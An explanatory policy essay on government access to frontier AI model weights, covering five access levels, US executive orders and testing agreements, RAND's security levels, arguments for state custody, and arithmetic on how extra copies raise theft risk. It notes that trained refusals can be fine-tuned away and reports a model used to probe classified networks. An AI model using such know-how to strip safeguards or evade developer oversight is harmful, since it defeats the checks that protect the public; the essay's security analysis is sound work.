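# Whether a home government's access to frontier model weights is a security asset or a liability

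## What does it mean for a government to hold or reach a model's weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude work by putting a user's text through a very long series of multiplications and additions that use these numbers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting text and carrying out tasks. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, which run to terabytes for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anyone with those files and enough computers can run the model.

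Governments care about model weights because the models have become good at tasks that matter to armies and intelligence services, above all finding flaws in software. The developer's home government, whose law binds the company first, is best placed to ask for the weights. By 2026 US officials were testing unreleased models, using others on classified networks, and running at least one on a government supercomputer. All three are called "government access", though they give the government very different powers.

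### What a holder can do that a customer cannot

A paying customer sends requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answers, so the customer never receives the weights. This lets the developer log every request, screen it for prohibited uses, refuse it, close the account, or replace the model with a newer one overnight.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, without going through the developer and without anyone else seeing the requests. They can copy the files, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further to change its behavior, and they can remove its safeguards. Some of those safeguards (the filters and the monitoring) are separate programs on the developer's servers, so they don't come with a copy of the weights. The rest are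 in the weights themselves, as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning can remove that tendency.

All of this costs very little compared with building the model. RAND (2024), a nonprofit US research organization that studied how to protect weights from theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and the years of data collection and research behind the model. Beyond the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and a competent attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

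Theft of weights is also permanent, because a developer can't revoke stolen weights the way it could change a stolen password. It still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft for a while, and once it does, it has no way to disable the other copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it relied on concern a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The developer's loss shrinks somewhat as newer models overtake the stolen one, but a model that could help someone write an attack program last year can still do so this year.

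### Five levels of access

The table below sorts government access into five levels, from lightest to heaviest, by who can do what to the weights. It shows what is technically possible. A contract or statute can still forbid some of those actions, and much of the argument in later sections is about how reliable such legal limits are.

| Level | What the government has | Who can copy the weights | Who can change them | Who can switch the model off |
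| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | Facts about the model, its test results and any incidents | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Testing access | Use of the model, sometimes with safeguards reduced | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted use | A model running for it on a classified cloud that a contractor operates | The developer and, in practice, the contractor | The developer, usually through updates that the contractor installs | The contractor, and the developer where the network lets it in |
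| Government copy | Weights on machines that the government controls | The developer and the government | Each can change its own copy | Each can switch off only its own copy |
| Ownership | The company itself | The government | The government | The government |

A government can require developers to report incidents involving a model's weights without having access to the weights. In June, Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, proposed federal rules that define a "critical safety incident", and the definition starts with the unauthorized removal of a model's weights or malicious tampering with them. A duty to report such incidents would let a government learn of a theft but would give it no means of preventing one.

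The US government has more years of practice with testing access than with any other level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, is in charge of this testing. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed in August 2024, and that CAISI has since renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities. That brings the total to five developers. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

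Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful for testing because a tester can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Government testers can therefore already see behavior that no customer sees, without holding the weights. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST did not explain in its announcement whose machines run the model during these tests. This matters because a model can run on an isolated network only if its weights are on that network.

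The center has since been renamed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, following a presidential order of September 29, 2026 that, as the Commerce Department explains, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The sections below keep the older name, which is still the familiar one. Whom the center answers to may also be changing, and that would matter more than the name. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a developer agrees to testing by a standards agency, other parts of the government may also learn the results, and the developer has limited say over which parts.

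### The preview in the June order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second route to testing access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This period precedes the partner release, which often comes before the public release. The order disclaims any licensing or permit requirement.

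An earlier draft had a 90-day review window. Ferren and Nguyen write in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that the president pulled that version in May over worries that such a long review would hurt American companies competing with China. Ferren expects the companies to take part anyway, if only to head off stricter rules later.

The order does not use the word "weights". It says developers are to provide "access", subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which suggests the drafters thought a model might leak from the government itself. The order left the details to a framework that the White House finished in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but has not published, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS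 News, 2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether a developer that takes part may also share a model with a foreign government, two of the gaps listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). So outsiders cannot tell whether access means a login to the model or a copy of its weights. Judging only by the order's wording, the preview most likely belongs at the level of testing access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only, because in June 2026 the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

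### From hosted use to a government copy

The Pentagon's deals go beyond testing, since they are meant for the military to use the models in its own work. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google for use on classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), though the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June memorandum counts eight companies. The Examiner also reports that Claude had until then been the only AI tool allowed in classified settings. That can be true only of the Pentagon's own systems, because a nuclear weapons laboratory under the Energy Department had been running an OpenAI model on a classified network since the previous summer.

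These deals look like hosted use. A model for classified work usually runs in a walled-off part of a commercial cloud. The contractor that operates the cloud installs the weights, applies updates and keeps the machines running, and the government gets the model's output. However, the public descriptions refer only to deployment on the department's "classified networks", a phrase that would fit a government copy just as well.

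There is less doubt about Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of the model o3, according to Keating (2026) in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a report for Vox. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes Keating's account of the delivery.

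By late August Venado was on a classified network. Researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) share the machine, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed studying how plutonium ages as one of its uses. The laboratory's director called Venado "a government computing resource", which puts the arrangement at the fourth level of the table. Technically, the people who administer Venado could copy o3 or fine-tune it, and OpenAI could not stop them over the internet. Neither side has published the contract terms, so it isn't publicly known whether the administrators are allowed to do this. A government copy also doesn't improve by itself. o3 was a frontier model when the briefcases arrived, and it is well behind the frontier now. A government that wants to stay current has to keep asking the developer for new files, so the developer keeps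 some influence.

Neither the June order nor the memorandum that followed three days later provides for the state to take ownership of a developer.

### What NSPM-11 is for

That memorandum, signed on June 5, 2026, is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It sets policy for how the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies adopt AI, and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Trump's stated aim is for these agencies to have the most advanced models without delay, from several suppliers, and to be confident that the tools will be available in a crisis. The policy's four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability.

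The assurance pillar bears most directly on the weights. Agencies must make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that the armed forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a ban on "kill switches", with the loss of contracts as the penalty. The demand came after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over limits on military use. Trump did not order agencies to obtain copies of the weights, so the demand concerns the last two columns of the table and not the copying column. But a copy on government machines would be one obvious way to meet it, and the memorandum also calls for new high-security computing facilities on which future models could run.

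Another provision gave the defense and energy departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days to build partnerships with willing companies to help secure their technology, for example by sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff, staging practice attacks and strengthening data centers. A government can do all of this without holding the weights, though people who argue about government access often conflate protecting weights with holding them.

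### How well guarded the weights are now

The usual yardstick is a scale of five security levels that RAND set out in its 2024 study. Each level names the kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who go after whatever looks easy.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: the ordinary operations of the most capable states' cyber agencies.
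- SL5: those same states when the target is a top priority and they spend accordingly.

RAND built the scale from a list of 38 ways to steal weights and interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and people who protect weights at frontier companies. The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do but much less about what states can do, so the upper end of the scale is less certain. RAND also assumed a foreign thief who works in secret. It warned that an organization would have a significantly harder time protecting its weights in a country whose own intelligence services run operations at home. A developer could in principle reach SL5 and still have no defense against a lawful order from its own government, because such an order is not theft.

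Developers make modest claims about their own security, and even these come from interested parties. According to ailabwatch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said in August 2025 that their security would keep extremists from stealing their most powerful models. They made the claim because those models might help extremists build biological weapons. By the companies' account, the models would not give states such help, so this argument did not require them to keep states out. Few of the companies commit to a level on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind comes closest, with a framework that recommends protection from about SL2 up to about SL4 as models grow more capable, but ailabwatch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* found no details that would make the plan credible. It also judged OpenAI's stated measures to be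 SL2 or slightly better.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 outside assessment by attacksurfaceai, is slightly more favorable. It places frontier companies broadly at SL3, which would stop criminals and insiders but not a nation-state. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Gaining access to a model is less serious than taking its weights, but SL3 is supposed to stop attackers of that sort. None of these ratings comes from a published audit, but neither the companies nor the outside assessors claim that a frontier developer can keep out a determined foreign state.

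People draw opposite conclusions from that, and some see merit in both. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that joint work between AI companies and the nuclear laboratories may deter some thieves but also gives thieves more targets.

One view is that a developer's home government should see, guard or hold frontier weights, because the country's security depends on them and a private company cannot protect them from foreign states on its own. The opposing view is that each additional holder gives thieves another target, and that a developer becomes less independent if its government can reach its weights, which limits what it can refuse and what it can promise its customers.

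## Why do some argue that the state should guard or hold frontier models?

The best-known case for state involvement comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has since founded an AI investment fund. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he forecast that companies would build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a skilled human) by around 2027 and superintelligence (AI far more capable than that) soon after. Two of the essays, *Lock Down the Labs* and *The Project*, discuss who should guard such systems and who should be in charge of them.

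### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner began by arguing that AI companies can't keep out a determined foreign state. Even in fairly ordinary times, intelligence agencies have hacked phones using only the phone number, altered Google's source code and infiltrated an atomic weapons program whose network had no outside connection. The AI companies, he wrote, had the security of a startup. Google's was probably the best, but US prosecutors alleged that one of its engineers got AI code out by pasting it into a notes app and saving the notes as PDFs. Google DeepMind rated itself 0 on its own 0-to-4 security scale. Aschenbrenner expected much heavier attacks once China's leaders took AGI seriously and made it their spies' top priority.

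He feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself much more than the theft of GPT-4, which he didn't think would matter much. China could use a model that did its own research to build better ones, and the American lead would vanish. He thought the US could slow down and make its systems safe if it led by one or two years, but would have to race if it led by only one or two months.

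Aschenbrenner also argued that only the government has the means to stop such theft. A company can't threaten leakers with prison or put its staff through security clearance vetting, and it lacks the NSA's knowledge of state hackers. He cited an unnamed security expert, who estimated that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if stealing them were its top priority. By the expert's estimate, getting the odds down to single digits would more or less take a government project. The argument depends heavily on this expert's judgment, which readers can't check. Aschenbrenner admitted that the government's own record is imperfect, and his list of thefts includes 22 million security clearance files stolen from the US government.

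He concluded from this that a state-led project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He did not think it had to be literal nationalization. It might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of cloud providers, AI companies and the government, with the companies agreeing "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" to merge. The core researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a prediction, but he plainly recommended it too.

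If companies need the government's help to be secure, the government should help them, but that doesn't mean it should run a merged project. To justify a merged project, Aschenbrenner needs either the anonymous expert's estimate or a separate argument about who should command so powerful a technology. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that his forecast is "performative", meaning that telling Washington a race is coming makes the race more likely. That may well be true, but it doesn't affect whether companies can keep spies out.

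### How his predictions look in late 2026

He was right that alarming demonstrations would get Washington's attention. One example he gave was a model that could hack critical systems by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations because of its hacking ability. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

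He also expected officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already called for one by 2025. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, responded to that call. The Pentagon's classified deals with AI companies do look something like its dealings with Boeing.

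The merger Aschenbrenner predicted hasn't happened, and federal policy is moving in the other direction. In the NSPM-11 memorandum, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told agencies to buy from several. A merged national project would be an extreme case of that dependency. His forecast window runs to 2028, so he could still be right.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about leaks is harder to check because successful spying usually stays secret. He wrote that key breakthroughs would reach the Chinese state within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. He also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in early 2025, experts put China only seven to ten months behind, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is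 a National Security Priority*. Leaks could explain such a small gap, but so could good Chinese research or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

People who want the state to have access to frontier models often treat four arguments as one. They want the government to know what the models can do, to be able to rely on them in a crisis, to have the final say over them, and to protect them from theft. These goals require very different levels of access.

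### Knowing what the models can do

The most capable models are usually ones that a company is still testing or using internally. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece warned that Chinese hackers who target these models could learn more about American AI than American leaders know. An administration official made a similar point in April 2026, telling Axios that the government "has a responsibility to evaluate every model" (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The same official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" in its warnings about Mythos.

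Testing access is the lowest level that meets this need. With reporting alone, officials would have to rely on a company's account of its own model, and the company may have commercial reasons to exaggerate the model's abilities or play down its dangers. Testers need to use the model, which they can do without holding its weights.

The NSA seems to have wanted Anthropic's Mythos badly enough to use it against its own department's policy. The Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain government systems and contracts. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview anyway. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to its article *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). TechRepublic reported that the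 NSA started with its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's.

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. A Tom's Hardware summary of that report, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026), says the newspaper's sources didn't know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. An August report that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on networks in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran is weaker evidence because it comes second-hand through a Russian security news site (Antipov, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, 2026).

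This rests largely on anonymous sources, and some of the more dramatic claims have not held up well. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the NSA's director had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood, and that the agency's own testers had been using the model in an authorized exercise to find weaknesses in internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) gives both versions. Even the milder one is a good argument for early testing, because an agency wants to find those weaknesses before a foreign state does. But none of these reports states that the NSA has the weights.

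### Counting on the models in a crisis

An army that plans its operations around a model needs to know that the model will still work during a war. The White House memorandum calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". Some defense officials told Axios that Anthropic's refusal to allow every lawful use showed that the military couldn't rely on the company when it needed it. Anthropic denies this.

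Hosted use is the lowest level of access that would be enough, provided that the contract forbids a cutoff and that the cloud contractor, rather than the developer, controls the machines. The government would then depend on the contractor, which is a real weakness but a familiar one, since armies depend on contractors for many things. A government copy gives stronger assurance, and it may be the only option if a system has to keep running when the contractor's cloud is out of reach or the contractor might refuse to provide service. Of the four arguments, this one best supports a government copy.

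However, the clearest public example of a cutoff came from the government. Two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the June export controls on Anthropic's models, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. A promise from Anthropic to keep the service running would not have helped, because Anthropic was obeying an order. A copy on the NSA's machines might have kept working, but the administration could presumably have avoided the problem more easily by exempting its own agencies from the order.

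The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and urgent operations. They must report each exception to the White House within 30 days. An agency that depends on one of these companies can therefore keep using its model for a while without taking custody of the weights.

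### Putting elected officials in charge

Aschenbrenner's other main argument for a state project would apply even if the companies had perfect security. He thought superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that no one should leave such a weapon "under the unilateral command of a random CEO". An executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. Democracies have put their armies under elected governments, and courts, constitutions and professional norms have long kept those armies in check. He wrote in *The Project* that the special governance structures of AI companies, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested".

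How much access this argument supports depends on what "in charge" means. If it means that elected officials set the rules for what companies may build and sell, they can do that by law, and reporting may be enough to let them enforce it. If it means that officials command the model itself, they need something close to ownership. A government copy wouldn't be enough, because the company executive could still use the original as before. The argument therefore gives little support to the middle of the scale, where most actual government access falls.

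Aschenbrenner favored the strong version because he thought ordinary regulation would be too slow. He expected that once AI was improving itself, there would be a year in which the situation changed every week and officials had to make decisions more like a wartime government's than a safety regulator's. Someone who expects slower progress, or who thinks Congress could write the emergency powers in advance, has much less reason to go beyond laws and reporting requirements.

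State control also doesn't guarantee control by elected officials. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Congress, and even the vice president, didn't know about the Manhattan Project. He suggested that the Senate confirm the leaders of an AI project, which is sensible, but state custody doesn't by itself require this. A secret program run by a few appointees could hold every copy of the weights and still answer to almost no elected officials.

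### Keeping the models from thieves

Preventing theft is the most common reason given for state custody, but it justifies less government access than the other reasons do. The government can help a company guard its weights without being able to use or copy them. At the lowest level of access, the company only reports to officials, so that they know what needs guarding and hear about attacks.

The case for the state helping companies protect their models, as opposed to taking custody of them, is strong. In the 2024 RAND study that set out the SL1 to SL5 security scale, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues judged that companies could not yet reach SL5, the highest level, and would likely need help from national security agencies to do so. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, also said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to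 work together. She co-leads a task force of about 40 people that is trying to make SL5 possible for American companies. By her informal estimate, most frontier companies were then finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

As for what the government has that companies lack, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a second RAND study, interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the cybersecurity field. They asked which protections companies find hardest and where the government could offer something unique. Three kinds of help stood out, along with work on common standards:

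- Threat intelligence. Spy agencies may know that a foreign service is targeting a company, and by what method, long before the company notices anything.
- Personnel vetting. An employer can check a résumé and a criminal record, but it has no access to the classified files that might connect an applicant to a foreign service.
- Penetration testing. Government teams can attack a company's systems in the way a hostile state would, and then explain how they got in.

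The government's offer in section 4(c) of NSPM-11 closely follows this list. It includes protection against distillation, joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", and the kind of technical support defense contractors get, as well as the threat intelligence, vetting, practice attacks and data center security mentioned earlier. The NSA's AI Security Center is one of the main channels. The deadline for developing these partnerships was October 3, 2026. The offer is open to "willing" companies, and the section includes no request for their weights in return.

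### Does protection require a copy?

The main reply to people who want state custody for security is that the government can help protect the weights without holding a copy. Everything on RAND's list can be provided at the developer's own buildings. If the weights are badly guarded in San Francisco, putting a second set in a government vault doesn't stop thieves from taking the first. The Cipher Brief's piece says that companies can't handle state hackers alone, but it proposes early warnings, published security guidance and a lead agency to coordinate support, not government custody.

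Aschenbrenner also wanted to protect companies' algorithmic secrets, the methods they use to train better models, which in 2024 he thought mattered even more than the weights. State custody of the weights wouldn't protect these secrets, which are much harder to lock up. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways they could get out, and notes that some can be passed on in a brief conversation or by a glance at a screen. Protecting them mostly means guarding people and offices.

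Government help also has drawbacks. Thiergart warned that security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that compartmentalizing knowledge, as secret programs do, would slow the work far too much. Few engineers would agree to move to the desert, where Aschenbrenner imagined the project. Thiergart wanted the government to adapt its methods to the industry and invent new ones where existing ones don't fit.

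The best reply is that companies may not take the help, or may not act on it, if security slows them down. In Aschenbrenner's own example, strong security slows a company's research by 10%. The country would gladly accept that slowdown to avoid having everything stolen, but a company that accepted it alone would fall behind its rivals, so each waits for the others. Mitch and colleagues describe the same pressure and cite former employees who said their companies had been lax about safety and security to avoid slowing down. The slowdown could be well over 10%. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security good enough to stop a state would slow research "a lot". *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching SL5 would take perhaps five years of research and development, which is a long time for a company to spend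 on something its competitors may skip.

This seems right to me​​

 as far as it goes, and it goes as far as compulsion. Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to improve security, drawing on the rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records and other sensitive fields. They rated voluntary cooperation low both for the security it would achieve and for the likelihood that companies would comply. They rated mandatory government standards high on both, and thought such standards had the best chance of stopping states. Under those standards, inspectors would visit, government teams would attack the company's systems as a test, and a company that failed could face penalties or a suspension of its operations. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, since no one has tried such a regime on AI companies. The researchers also expected it to burden companies the most, and warned that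 strict rules could shut out smaller firms or help Chinese competitors. But none of the four approaches has the government hold the weights.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) reaches a similar position from a more hawkish starting point. He compares AI companies to private nuclear facilities and wants the riskiest models classified as state secrets and kept in government-audited data centers with security-cleared staff. Even so, he thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary.

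The argument for requiring companies to secure their weights becomes an argument for state custody only if no company could reach SL5 in its own buildings, even with a legal requirement and government help. In that case, the weights should move to a site that the state guards, and the developer should give up the copies it keeps elsewhere. Aschenbrenner's project would work roughly like this, with researchers and computers at the same guarded site. This is much more drastic than giving the government a copy, because the developer could no longer work anywhere else, but it would at least protect the weights that thieves are after.

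## Does every extra holder make theft more likely?

When OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos, it kept its own copy. Most government copies would likewise add a second holder of the weights, and a thief who needs only one set can choose which holder to attack. In their 2024 study, Nevo and colleagues warned that thieves can still steal a well-guarded developer's model if less secure copies exist elsewhere. Even SL2 calls for developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems.

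### The arithmetic

Suppose a developer has a yearly risk p_L of losing a model's weights to a thief (L for laboratory), and a government with its own copy has a yearly risk p_G. Assume for now that the risks are independent, so that a theft from one holder makes a theft from the other neither more nor less likely. The developer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p_L, and the government with probability 1 − p_G. Multiplying these gives the chance that both are safe, and the chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

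P = 1 − (1 − p_L)(1 − p_G)

The right measure is the chance of at least one theft, because a rival state that already has the weights gains nothing by stealing them again from another holder.

The percentages below are illustrative. Nevo and colleagues scored how feasible each kind of attack is for each class of attacker, but those scores don't convert into yearly odds.

| Arrangement | Developer's yearly risk | Government's yearly risk | Chance of at least one theft |
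| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer alone, no help | 10% | No copy | 10% |
| Government copy, no help | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Government copy and government help | 4% | 5% | 8.8% |
| Government help, no copy | 4% | No copy | 4% |

Supporters of a government copy can point out that a developer that trades one for help with its security lowers its risk of theft from 10% to 8.8%. Critics can answer that the same help without the copy would lower it to 4%. Both are right, but they disagree about which alternative is realistic. If the government would help only in exchange for the weights, 10% is the fair comparison. But the White House has already offered the help in section 4(c) of NSPM-11 without asking for weights, so 4% is the better benchmark.

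It's also possible to work out how much help would pay for a copy. Call the developer's new risk q. The package breaks even when the chance that both holders are safe equals the developer's old chance of being safe alone:

(1 − q)(1 − 0.05) = 1 − 0.10

That gives 1 − q = 0.90 / 0.95, so q is about 5.3%. The help has to cut the developer's risk almost in half just to offset the risk from the extra copy. The general formula is q = (p_L − p_G) / (1 − p_G). If the government guards its copy no better than the developer does without help, q is zero or negative. No amount of help can then make up for the extra copy, so trading a copy for help doesn't make sense on security grounds alone.

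An extra copy adds p_G × (1 − p_L) to the total risk, so the amount it adds depends on the developer's own risk of theft. If the developer's risk is 10%, the government's copy adds 4.5 percentage points. If the developer's risk were 60%, the same copy would add only 2 points. If the developer had reduced its risk to 1%, the copy would raise the total to about 6%. A government copy therefore adds little risk while companies are easy to rob, but becomes the main source of risk once they are secure. This is awkward for anyone who wants the government both to fix the companies' security and to keep a copy, because the copy adds more risk as that security improves.

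### Testing the assumptions

The holders' risks of theft are unlikely to be independent. Companies and agencies run much of the same software, and Nevo and colleagues note that states invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used programs because they can use one flaw in many operations. Suppliers also overlap. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, Ofonagoro (2026) reports that incidents at the three companies involved a single outside testing vendor.

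This kind of overlap lowers the chance of at least one theft. If thieves stole from the government only in years when they also stole from the developer, that chance would be 10%, the same as if the government had no copy. If the two thefts never happened in the same year, it would be 15%. The worked example assumes the thefts are independent and gives 14.5%, which is close to the worst case for those two risks.

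That helps the case for a copy, but only if adding the second holder leaves the first holder's risk unchanged, and it may not. The developer has to send files and updates to the government, some staff will have access to both sites, and a thief who gets into one may find a way into the other. If these connections raised the developer's own risk from 10% to 12%, the total would be 16.4%, higher than the original figures could produce however the two risks were related. CSIS made this point about the nuclear laboratories' work with AI companies, saying that each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another route and that they can take valuable data from the weaker partner without breaching the laboratory. Its example was Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

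The formula also assumes that the government's copy is held in addition to the developer's. If it replaced the developer's copy, the total risk of theft would be the government's 5%, half the developer's 10%. Replacement is hard to arrange for a model on public sale, because someone has to keep the weights on machines that customers can reach.

More than one company usually has the weights before any government does. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement from OpenAI that it shared the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models with nobody outside the company except Microsoft. When an agency uses a model on a cloud whose operator already has them, the weights may reach more machines and staff without reaching another organization. A single company can also have copies scattered around its own systems. After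 a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI moved the saved versions of one family of research models into restricted storage, removed copies from the places where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. Securing copies in this way might reduce the risk of theft more than refusing the government a copy would.

The 5% risk of theft from the government's copy is probably the assumption that matters most. A government can keep its copy on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can't do that, and Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The government's copy might therefore be far safer than the original. If its risk is 0.5%, the total risk without any government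 help is about 10.5% instead of 14.5%. To break even, that help would have to cut the developer's risk only from 10% to about 9.5%, which modest help could plausibly achieve.

This is a good reply to the attack-surface argument, and a single well-isolated copy may well be worth having on those terms, but the reply's strength depends on whether 0.5% is realistic. CSIS cautions that even the air-gapped networks for classified nuclear weapons work "are not immune to cyberattacks", and that the unclassified research and support systems around them are less isolated. Someone has to carry the weights in, and again whenever the government wants a newer model. The copy also needs its own administrators, and trusted insiders have leaked secrets from guarded sites before, including the wartime atomic bomb project. Some experts in the 2024 study thought weights can't be secure unless the number of people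 with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a small number was unnecessary or unworkable.

### One government, several networks

So far the government has been a single holder with a single copy. Section 4(f) of NSPM-11 points toward a more distributed arrangement. It gave the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of war and energy, and the director of the NSA 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to start "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave is a section of a computer system with its own boundary and access rules.

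The provision doesn't say the enclaves are classified, though many in these agencies surely are, and it doesn't require anyone to copy weights. An exchange could run the model in one place and take requests from the other enclaves, or it could let each enclave download its own copy. The first option needs connections between enclaves, and agencies isolate their most sensitive networks to avoid such connections. An isolated network needs its own copy of the weights, so isolation tends to increase the number of copies even as it makes each one safer.

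Suppose five government networks each hold the weights, and each has a 2% yearly risk of theft, well below the 5% in the first example. The chance of a theft from at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Including a developer with a 10% risk raises the total to 18.6%. If government help cuts the developer's risk to 4%, the total is still 13.2%. To bring the total back down to the developer's original 10%, that help would have to cut the developer's risk to about 0.4%, which is hard to imagine for a company that, by outside assessments, can't yet keep out a determined state.

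These figures overstate the danger if the networks share weaknesses, which they probably do. With five networks at 2% each, the chance of losing at least one copy is between 2% and 10%, depending on how much the risks overlap. Better isolation would also reduce the danger substantially. If each network's risk were 0.5%, five independent networks would have a combined risk of about 2.5%.

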